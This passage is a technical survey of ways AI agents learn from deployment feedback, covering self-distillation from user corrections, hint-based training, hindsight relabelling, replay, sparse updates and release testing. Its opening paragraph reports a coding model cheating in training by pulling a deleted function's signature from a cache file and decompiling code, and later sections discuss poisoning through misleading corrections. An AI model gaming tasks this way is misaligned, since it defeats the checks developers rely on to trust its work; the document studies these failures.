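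Cursor's own experience is also mixed. Monitoring the editing rate revealed that Composer was asking too many questions, but Cursor also caught cheating in simulation, without involving users. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks that required it to rebuild deleted features, Cursor used automated monitoring tools to discover that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and had decompiled Java code to reconstruct another program's interface.

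Coding users have some advantages as judges because they can run the program, and bad code eventually causes them trouble. But they often accept code without checking it, as the higher rate of vulnerabilities in mostly agent-written sessions suggests. Composer's users also usually react within an hour, so their reactions can miss errors that appear later. If the billing agent's fix is wrong in a way that only an accountant will notice weeks later, the developer may keep the edit without complaining. The rollout then receives a good reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that caused the error.

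## Learning from corrections and failed attempts

Suppose the billing agent edits a function as its fix without reading the settings file, which sets the rounding rule. The developer replies, "you should have checked the settings file first". A judge can turn this reply into a score of −1, but training on that score would discourage even the useful work of finding the right function. Because the score doesn't include the developer's suggestion, training would make the agent less likely to edit straight away but not specifically more likely to read the settings file.

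A language model can usually act on such a reply while the reply is in its context. If the developer asked for a second attempt, the agent would probably open the settings file. Several groups have tried to turn this temporary improvement into a change in the weights. Liu and colleagues rewrote criticised answers from chat logs and fine-tuned on the new versions, with mixed results. Self-distillation takes its signal from the original answer, without rewriting it.

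### How self-distillation uses a correction

In self-distillation, the same model serves as student and teacher. The student's input is only what the agent knew when it acted, while the teacher's input also includes the correction. Both calculate the probability of each token in the answer that the agent actually gave. The training signal for token yᵢ is the difference

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

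Here x is the request and earlier conversation, o is the correction, and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before yᵢ. Training uses Aᵢ as the reward for token yᵢ. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that, on average, this has the same effect as reducing the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every position.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the billing agent's possible next actions is a single token:

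| Next action | Probability without the correction | Probability with the correction | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 60% | 10% | −1.79 |
| Read the settings file | 30% | 85% | +1.04 |
| Run the tests | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |

The agent chose to edit, so that token gets a signal of −1.79. The correction hardly affects the tokens that name the right function, so their signal is close to zero. A method that uses the whole table also raises the probability of reading the file, which the agent never tried.

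The correction gives training a direction, which is missing when a model trains on all of its own outputs. If the correction doesn't change the model's probabilities, the update is zero.

### Combining scores with hints

Most replies don't contain a correction, so self-distillation alone leaves much of the record unused. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines self-distillation with ordinary scores. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. After each of the agent's actions, a judge model reads the response, such as a user's reply or a tool's output.

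The judge votes +1, −1 or 0, and the system can take the majority of several votes. The judge is instructed to count an attempt as a success if the user says thanks or moves on, and as a failure if the user asks for any change. Under these rules, the billing agent would get +1 if the user replied "ok, now the export page", whether or not its fix worked. Because each request has only one attempt, Wang and colleagues use the score itself as the credit, without subtracting a group average.

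The judge also decides whether the reply shows how the agent could have done better. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't, but an error message that points to a particular line does. If there is a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the settings file before changing any code." The system generates three such hints and adds one of them to the teacher's prompt. Without a usable correction, the action contributes only its score. The complete loss is

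L = w_score · L_score + w_hint · L_hint

with both weights set to 1.

To choose among the three hints, the system compares the four most probable tokens at each position with and without each hint, and picks the hint that leaves the most tokens in common. This is meant to keep training stable, because a vague or misdirected hint can make the teacher favour tokens that the student almost never produces, which leads to extreme updates. But overlap measures only how little a hint changes the model's predictions, and an empty hint would overlap perfectly. The system may therefore choose a bland hint over a useful one that changes the predictions more.

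The system also clips each difference in log probability, limiting it to between −1 and +1 in the experiments with personal assistants. In the table above, −1.79 becomes −1 and +1.04 becomes +1. It then multiplies each value by the student's probability for that token, which gives −0.6 for editing, +0.3 for reading the file and −0.07 for running the tests. In a separate experiment on mathematics with tools, the model's answers kept getting longer. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without clipping, and a fifth did with clipping.

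### Sessions needed to learn a preference

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users simulated by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!" The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Users never stated their preference in the opening message, so the model had to retain it from earlier sessions. A method counted as successful once the model's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

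The table shows the average number of sessions needed, over five trials. In joint training, the three users shared one model.

| Method | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory system) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining hints and scores led to faster learning than using either alone. Hints carry more information but are rare, and under joint training the model needed about twice as many sessions with hints alone as with scores alone. The combined method needed 31.0 sessions when it used only the token that the agent had produced, instead of the four most probable tokens. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning about probable tokens that the agent did not produce.

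With a separate model for each user, training was no faster than saving notes. For the student, it took 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training helped because the three preferences are related. Another possible reason is that the system updates the model after every 16 samples, and three users supply those samples faster than one. Users with opposite preferences might not benefit from sharing a model. Unlike trained weights, saved notes take up context in every session, but users can read and delete them.

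The benefit also depends on choosing good hints. In joint training with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, success took 12.5 sessions with hints chosen by overlap, 16.1 with hints chosen at random, and 15.8 with scores alone, so choosing hints at random removed the whole advantage.

These preferences were simple enough to check by length or key phrases. After training, the assistant responded to one correct piece of arithmetic with several paragraphs of praise, including "Brilliant work!" and emoji. That response fits the simulated teacher's preferences, but it doesn't show that the comments became more useful. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the model kept its other abilities.

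### Using the next message directly

Kleine Buening and colleagues put the user's next message directly into the teacher's prompt, without the judge or the hints, and instruct the teacher to use it as a guide for answering the original request. In one example, a user received a draft email and asked for a more formal version. The words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" in the draft got strongly negative signals. When the user instead followed up with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout the draft.

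They trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of user feedback. The table gives results for the two Qwen models on tests of chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0), instruction following (IFEval), mathematics and coding (ArenaHard), and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
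|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-distillation, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, WildFeedback | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Self-distillation, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

Self-distillation caused little forgetting. The largest loss in the table is 1.2 points, and Qwen3-8B's scores on three other tests of knowledge and common sense barely changed. Two Olmo models mostly improved by less than two points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers did much more damage, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo had written some of them and Qwen3-4B already outperformed it on many of these tests. With self-distillation, a model can learn from a weak answer because it doesn't have to imitate that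 answer. The data were also off-policy, so the method tolerates some mismatch between the data and the model, at least in chat. None of these benchmarks includes long agent tasks.

The random WildChat conversations, which are closer to unfiltered deployment data, still produced small gains in chat quality and instruction following, though scores on hard prompts fell by 0.6 points. Filtering for feedback therefore helps, but training doesn't collapse without it.

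The method weakly reinforces some answers that nobody assessed. Kleine Buening and colleagues observed that a change of topic sometimes produced slightly positive signals, especially on tokens the model had been unsure about. The effect is much smaller than that of treating "ok, now the export page" as a success, but in both cases the user's moving on is taken as approval.

A reply can also contain information the agent could not have had. If the developer writes "I meant the German invoices", the teacher favours German invoices, and training makes the student more likely to guess them next time. The rewritten answers in Liu and colleagues' data had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues try to limit it by telling the judge that a tool's output was not available to the agent until it called the tool.

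### Self-distillation from demonstrations

A company may have examples of good work even when users leave no corrections. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration into the teacher's prompt. The student writes its own answer without the demonstration, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, the data is on-policy, which should cause less forgetting than imitating the demonstration directly.

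They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, and compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on the new task and the second is the average score on six unrelated benchmarks.

| Task | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
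| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and lost at most one point on average, though training on chemistry lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.8. A model trained with self-distillation on the three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills, whereas one trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill soon after moving to the next task.

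*RL's Razor*, which Shenfeld also led, explains forgetting by how far a model's outputs move during training, and these results fit that explanation. With the demonstration in its prompt, the teacher solved every example in the tool-use task but stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's saved answers worked less well than training it on new answers it wrote itself, so on-policy data is still needed even with a good teacher.

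The method works only if the model can learn from an example in its context. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with supervised fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.

Shenfeld and colleagues found two further problems for an agent that keeps learning. Training became unstable when the teacher's weights changed at the same rate as the student's, because small random changes reinforced themselves. Using a moving average of the student's weights for the teacher solved this. Students also copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text in the prompt. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly prevented this, but the researchers call it a workaround.

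### Lessons written without labels

Some rollouts contain only tool outputs, with no correction or demonstration. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own lessons from such rollouts. It reads 15 to 50 of them one after another and adds general rules or strategies to a list, without being told which attempts succeeded. It does this ten times, producing ten lists.

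Training then uses self-distillation, with one of these lists in the teacher's prompt in place of a correction. The student continues from saved points in other rollouts, so the training server needs no access to the user's computer. This suits deployment, where a company usually can't rebuild the environment an agent worked in. The updated model then goes back into use, collects new rollouts and writes new lists.

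Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games whose rules they had removed from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The table shows the percentage of games won in the first round, both with the experience in the prompt and after training it into the weights.

| Game, model and source of experience | In the prompt | In the weights |
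|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B: none | 7.3 | – |
| Lessons from Qwen3-4B's rollouts | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Lessons from its own rollouts | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct: none | 7.5 | – |
| Raw rollouts | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Lessons from its own rollouts | 18.2 | 21.4 |

Lessons worked much better than raw rollouts, which had almost no effect after training. A model also learned more from its own experience than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Further rounds improved the results more. On Frozen Lake, the small model's score for following instructions stayed close to its original level, but training on the teacher's answers lowered it.

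Dong and colleagues didn't test deliberately wrong lessons, but some of the lessons they print for Sokoban are wrong. In the game, X marks a box and O marks the place where the box belongs. The lessons describe X as an obstacle and tell the player to walk to O. They also warn against any step that doesn't reduce the distance to O, although a player often has to walk around a box to push it from the other side.

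A model trained on lessons of this sort still won more games. Some of the advice is sound, such as checking for walls before moving. The false advice can also work by accident, because a player who walks towards the target will push any box directly in the way. A wrong lesson can therefore persist if it often produces the right move.

The model only adds lessons to its list and never removes incorrect ones. Training then moves the student towards whatever the teacher does with that list in its prompt. The teacher's prompt warns that the lessons may be incorrect, but the trained student has neither the list nor the warning. In a game, the next round of rollouts may expose an incorrect lesson because the player gets stuck. But if a billing agent wrongly concludes that "this customer always rounds down", its later rollouts may contain no evidence against that conclusion.

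### Failed attempts as successes at another task

A failed attempt at one task can be a correct demonstration of another. Suppose a user asks an agent for a supplier below a certain price. The agent compares seven suppliers, but the cheapest is slightly too expensive. The agent has failed at this request, but the same steps would be a good answer to a request to compare seven suppliers and name the cheapest. Hindsight relabelling replaces the first request with the second and keeps the agent's actions unchanged. It adapts hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that treats whatever state an agent reached as if it had been the goal.

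Ding automates this for language-model agents. A classifier first discards attempts with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth recovering. A model then lists what each remaining attempt achieved, and GPT-4o mini writes a request that the attempt fulfils. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, checks the new request against the attempt. Both models must normally be at least 50% confident in the request. Of 3,000 failed WebArena attempts, 2,144 passed, and processing all of them cost $2.98.

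Adding these examples to successful rollouts raised scores by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone, across four models and two benchmarks. The table shows how label quality affected Qwen2.5-7B's results on WebArena. Human annotators judged which of the new requests were invalid.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Invalid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
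| Failures with random requests | 20.4% | not measured |
| Relabelled, no confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Relabelled, one judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Relabelled, full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |

The second judge and a rule that gives less weight to flawed attempts cut the share of invalid requests from 5.9% to 2.9%. Asking the same model twice left 4.4% invalid, which fits the earlier finding that similar judges tend to make the same mistakes. But even random requests gave a better result than successes alone, so accurate labels explain only part of the gain.

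The full method also trains on preference pairs. Each pair matches the same actions with two requests, the new one preferred and the original one rejected. This keeps the information that the attempt failed at its original goal. Without the pairs, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

Ding also ran two more rounds that added Qwen2.5-7B's own failures to the training data. Its success rate rose to 27.9% and then 28.2%. A better agent fails at harder tasks, and a smaller share of those failures could be relabelled. Failures caused by crashed tools were the least useful, while incomplete attempts and those that broke a condition, as in the supplier example, were the most useful.

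### Rewriting a failed attempt

Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, change the actions as well as the goal. In one example, an agent in a simulated building failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The model wrote a plan for reaching the star that left out the useless steps. If it later finds a shorter plan for the same goal, that plan replaces the old one.

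The agent stores these plans as text, and its weights stay the same. In ten simulated buildings, its average reward was 80% higher than a basic agent's and 42% higher than the next-best method's. The agent tried 40 of the invented plans, and 34 worked. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps, and in the other four the agent had departed from the plan.

The advantage was smaller on a second benchmark, where the agent had to find out which colleagues in a simulated organisation held a piece of information. Rewriting saved about 1.6 messages per question compared with the basic agent, but it was 4.6% less accurate than the best alternative, in which the model wrote general notes about its mistakes. The rule of keeping the shortest plan could also let a short plan that doesn't work block a longer one that does. Hu and colleagues consider this rare, because the model doesn't have to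 write a plan.

Training on rewritten attempts is riskier than saving them as notes, because the rewritten record no longer shows what would have happened. When Ding used the rewriting method to produce training data, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 26.5% after relabelling. Ding's explanation is that rewriting can amplify errors in reasoning.

### When the correction is wrong

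Learning from corrections assumes that the model can distinguish right corrections from wrong ones, because the size of the update depends on how much the model defers to a correction, whether or not it is right. Suppose the billing agent rounds an invoice correctly, which it does 70% of the time, and the developer misremembers the tax rule and replies "no, always round down". If the model defers to the developer, the probability of correct rounding might fall to 10% with the reply in the prompt. The signal is then ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ −1.95, a stronger penalty than the −1.79 for editing too early. If the model mostly keeps to its own answer and the probability falls only to 65%, the signal is −0.07 and the update is small.

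The prompts in these systems encourage deference to the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tell the teacher to use the user's message as a guide. Wang and colleagues tell their judge to treat every request for a change as negative feedback, and don't ask it to check whether a correction is true. Choosing between three hints doesn't help if they all repeat the user's mistake. Clipping limits the damage from one update, but it would change both −1.95 and −1.79 to −1, so the false correction would count as much as the true one.

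Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust the signal. Under idealised assumptions, it equals the user's hidden satisfaction with the answer plus a correction term. Even then, a satisfied user can be mistaken. The assumption that the teacher applies Bayes' rule is also doubtful for complaints. Under that rule, a reply makes the answers that would have prompted it more probable. A user is likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer and unlikely to write it after "YES", so strict use of Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable. The method works because the model treats the complaint as an instruction, which is also why a false complaint can mislead it.

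The experiments leave the assumption largely untested. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that unrelated replies do little harm, but a confident false correction is harder to ignore. In another test, they reversed a simulated user's preferred writing style after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour too. That is desirable for style, but it shows that training readily follows the user in either direction. In the chemistry experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used only demonstrations with the correct final answer and left noisy ones to future work. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without tools, the judge that wrote the hints had the true answers.

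Occasional mistakes don't seem to ruin training. The best evidence comes from the random WildChat conversations. Nobody had checked those replies, and some must have been wrong, yet the model's scores changed little or improved. A more direct test would be to use tasks with known answers, replace a growing share of the corrections with false ones, and measure when the gains disappear. Rahman and colleagues did this with answer labels.

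Deliberate manipulation would be harder to withstand than honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model and call for stronger filtering. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmful feedback from good feedback, and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt, which would again rely on the model's own judgment.

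Some corrections are easier to check than others. An agent told that it should have read the settings file can open the file and see whether it contains the rounding rule. A second model can also check relabelled requests by comparing them with the recorded actions. A developer could train only on corrections that a file, test or tool output confirms. But this would exclude personal preferences, such as a wish for shorter answers, which only the user can confirm. These methods learned such preferences within a few dozen interactions.

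## Updating, testing and releasing the model

Even if a filter accepts 30 of the billing agent's rollouts and all 30 are real successes, training on them can damage the agent's other abilities. A developer can limit the damage by replaying old examples, penalising change, training an adapter or updating only selected weights. Each method has drawbacks and none guarantees a better model, so the developer needs to test every new version before release.

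### Replay

Replay requires examples of the old tasks, and training on them takes computing time away from new lessons. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that the set of examples to replay grows with the model's experience. Modern models also go through many rounds of training, which makes it harder to choose examples that cover everything worth keeping.

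If the original training data are missing, an unmodified copy of the model can write examples to replace them. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used both original and model-written examples when training Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to work on a command line, follow instructions and use Welsh. These replayed examples made up about 22% of the 116,000 training examples.

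The resulting model, Jupiter-N, solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93.6% for the original. It also solved 29 of 55 command-line tasks (52.7%), up from 24 (43.6%), but a difference of five tasks could be due to chance.

Drayson didn't train the large model without replay, so these results don't show how much replay contributed. Trials with a 4-billion-parameter model suggest that replay mainly protects the skills covered by the replayed examples. Without replay, instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and mathematics from 85.8% to 81.7%. With chats and instruction-following examples replayed, instruction following was 88.2%, but mathematics was still only 81.1%. The comparison is rough because Drayson also changed other training settings between runs.

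CLaaS, the system by Fallah and colleagues that trains an adapter on live rollouts, uses replay to learn more from each attempt. It stores each rollout with its reward, trains on random batches from the store, and deletes a rollout after a set number of updates or when the store is full. With self-distillation, rollouts could be reused for up to 50 updates, twice as many as with the other algorithms. Because CLaaS deletes old rollouts, its replay can't protect skills that the agent hasn't used recently.

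### Penalties and adapters

A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. It increases the compute needed for training, because the original model also has to process the training examples, and it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, penalises changes to the weights instead:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures how important that weight is to earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the agent's log-odds of asking before deleting files were the sum of a shared number and a task-specific one. Suppose ten kinds of task depend equally on the shared number, so it is ten times as important as the invoice number. To lower the log-odds on invoice tasks by 4 with the smallest penalty, training reduces the shared number by 0.36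 and the invoice number by 3.64. The agent then still asks before 84% of deletions on export tasks, compared with 50% without the penalty. But the developer needs data from old tasks to estimate each weight's importance, and has to store that estimate along with the weight's old value.

A developer can restore the original model by unloading an adapter, but while the adapter is loaded it can change behaviour on every task. Its small size also limits what it can learn. Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Biderman and colleagues that models trained with LoRA adapters forget less than fully fine-tuned ones but also learn less. Adapters also don't protect against bad lessons, and freezing old ones didn't stop Kongsilp's self-judging agents from getting worse.

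### Updating only selected weights

Lin and colleagues looked for a way to learn new facts while leaving nearly all weights unchanged. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced part of one layer with a memory layer, a table of a million trainable slots of which each token uses only a few. Some slots help with grammar or other general knowledge, so changing them would affect unrelated text. To find slots specific to the new material, they gave each slot the score

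(share of the batch's lookups) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them used scores log(1001/1001) = 0, so training leaves it alone. For a slot that only nine of them used, the logarithm is about 4.6. In the main experiment, each update changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

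Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Its F1 score there fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse updates, though it learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. Sparse updates also caused less forgetting when the model learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages.

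The three methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. When Lin and colleagues used the same optimiser for all three, sparse updates still caused the least forgetting. Updating every slot that a batch used caused more forgetting than updating only the selected slots, so both the selection and the memory layer matter.

The main drawback is that the model needs a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. It is less clear that the method can teach an agent better habits, because Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, for which looking up documents is a natural alternative. A habit such as reading the settings before editing may also depend on widely used slots, which the score is designed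 to leave unchanged.

### When weights can replace stored experience

An agent can keep using its stored rollouts as text while it also trains on them. This raises the question of when the text is no longer needed. ENGRAM, the system by Yang and colleagues that decides separately for each skill whether to train on it, removes experience from the agent's searchable memory only after a test:

1. The system stores rollouts from the agent and a stronger model, labelled by skill and outcome.
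2. It sets some successful examples aside as test questions, or probes, and trains an adapter on others.
3. It gives the same probes to the updated model without the memory and to the original model with the memory.
4. If the updated model does well enough on a skill, the system archives that skill's records and uses the adapter for it from then on. For other skills, the records stay searchable.

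A skill passes if it contributed training examples and

A_weights − A_memory ≥ δ and A_weights > α

The two A values are the shares of probes that the original and updated models get right. A negative δ allows a small loss. The updated model must also score at least α, so it can't pass just because the original was also poor.

Yang and colleagues tested the procedure with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Three of the five skills passed. The updated model did worse than the original model with memory at parsing complex questions. It did better on questions with several answers, but stayed below the minimum. The table compares ways of deciding which of the 600 records to archive.

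| Archiving rule | Searchable records | F1 on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Archive nothing | 600 | 71.1 |
| Archive straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |
| Archive at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Archive after passing the test | 269 | 70.9 |

The test allowed the system to archive more than half of the records with little loss in performance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from keeping every record is −0.6 to +0.2 points, but it covers only one trained model. The test can also have very few probes. In an example from WebShop, the updated model passed the test for selecting product options by matching all three recorded actions. A model that chose correctly half the time would pass such a test one time in eight.

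Yang and colleagues made a single update in their main experiments and used neither replay nor a KL penalty. They leave longer sequences of updates to future work. In such a sequence, a later update might damage a skill whose records are already archived.

### Designing a release test

ENGRAM's probes cover only the skills the system has just trained. A release test also needs to cover abilities that nobody meant to change. For the billing agent, it should include invoices from customers who don't appear in the training data, since the agent might have memorized the others. It should also include older tasks, such as database queries and export pages, with a separate score for each domain.

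The developer should run the unmodified model on the same tasks as each updated version. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline, because ten updates that each lower the score by 0.2 points lower it by 2 points in total.

Detecting a loss of 2 points takes many tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of database queries before the update and 78% after it. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the two versions attempt different tasks, each needs about

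n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.02² ≈ 5,100

tasks. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Giving both versions the same tasks removes the variation in difficulty. If the update breaks 5% of the tasks and repairs 3%, the number falls to

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,230

With 100 tasks, the expected loss is two tasks, but chance typically shifts the result by about three. An agent that solves the same task on some attempts but not others also needs a larger test, because more of its results change by chance.

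These numbers are for one domain. Ten domains would need ten such tests. If each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The developer can retest a failed domain on new tasks before rejecting the update.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious failures. If the agent deletes the wrong customer's records once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Testing the dangerous situation directly is more efficient, for example by giving the agent two customers with the same name. A single new failure of this kind may be reason enough to block a release, regardless of the model's average performance.

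Some damage will still get through, so the developer needs to keep the earlier weights or adapter to roll back to, and a record of which lessons went into each version. ENGRAM keeps earlier approved adapters in use when a new one fails its test. Rolling back also discards the useful lessons learned since the earlier version. If the harmful lessons stay in the training store, the next update may bring the problem back.

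### Instability that averages hide

An agent's average success rate can stay the same while the agent gets much worse at some tasks. If the success rate rises from 80% to 81% on 95% of tasks and falls from 80% to 61% on the other 5%, the overall rate is still 80%.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar problem during training. Many reinforcement learning methods divide an action's probability under the current model by its probability under a reference model. After a tool call, the agent has to respond to outside text, and the reference model may give that response a very low probability. Even a modest update to the current model can then make the ratio very large.

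The variance of the updates grows with the average squared ratio. If 99% of tokens have a ratio of 1 and 1% have a ratio of 10, the average squared ratio is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, and that 1% of tokens contributes about half of it. The average size of the logarithm of the ratio is only 0.023, which can make the problem look small.

Microsoft observed this pattern in long training runs and reproduced it in a small experiment. The 95th percentile of the log-ratio's size grew steadily after tool calls but stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. Meanwhile, the average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence remained stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

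Microsoft recommends monitoring the steps after tool calls separately and considers limits on KL divergence and the ability to roll back essential. Its experiments were short and it reports no success rates, so it is unclear how often this instability leads to a worse agent. A release test should likewise score tasks with heavy tool use separately.

### Leaving the weights alone

An agent that stores its experience outside the model can't overwrite the model's weights, but it can still store a wrong lesson. Lorica (2026) describes an experiment in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* in which an incorrect note about a location kept sending an agent the wrong way until an offline review corrected it. Correct notes don't always help. One agent had stored the rule for every recurring puzzle, but it received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available.

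Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, developed JitRL, which uses stored experience to change the model's choices directly. After each attempt, a language model scores every step. The system stores each situation and action with a total of the scores that followed, in which later steps count for less. When a similar situation arises, it calculates Â, the difference between the average result of an action and the average result of all actions in those situations. It then adjusts the score z that the model gives to each action:

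z′ = z + βÂ

where β sets how strongly experience counts. In one example, an agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. It gave the "Catalog" menu a score of 0.90 and "Marketing", where the reviews actually were, 0.70. Experience changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only options, the probability of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

In their main comparison on websites, Li and colleagues report success rates of 60.0% for JitRL and 46.1% for WebRL, which trains the weights. The two methods used different base models in that comparison, so the table compares them with the same model in each row.

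| Setting | JitRL | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, separate training tasks, Llama 70B | 40.9% | 46.1% (WebRL) |
| Websites, learning during the test, Llama 8B | 33.0% | 27.3% (WebRL) |
| Text game Zork 1, Qwen3-32B, average score | 42.1 | 16.2 (GRPO) |

Weight updates did better when there was a collection of training tasks, though they cost about $9,900 compared with $200. JitRL was stronger when the agent had to learn from a few attempts during the test. The gap in the game depended partly on tuning. GRPO averaged 40.7 with better settings, but those settings used 64 games for each update, while JitRL learned from one game at a time.

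JitRL relies on a model to score the steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that wrong scores can make the agent worse. If the scoring model gives a high score to a false claim that a refund went through, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. A developer who finds the mistake can delete the record, which is much easier than removing one lesson from trained weights. JitRL also can't find actions that the base model would never propose.

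### Benchmarks for agents that learn

An agent can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore compare each agent with a copy that starts every task afresh. They define the gain as

(reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

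The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

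The table shows the average gain for two models with different kinds of memory. ACE is a system that updates a playbook of advice after each task.

| Model and memory | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
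| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE and the notes, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. The sequences were only tens of tasks long, whereas months of deployment produce more text than a context window can hold. None of the systems updated its weights, so the results don't show whether training would have done better.

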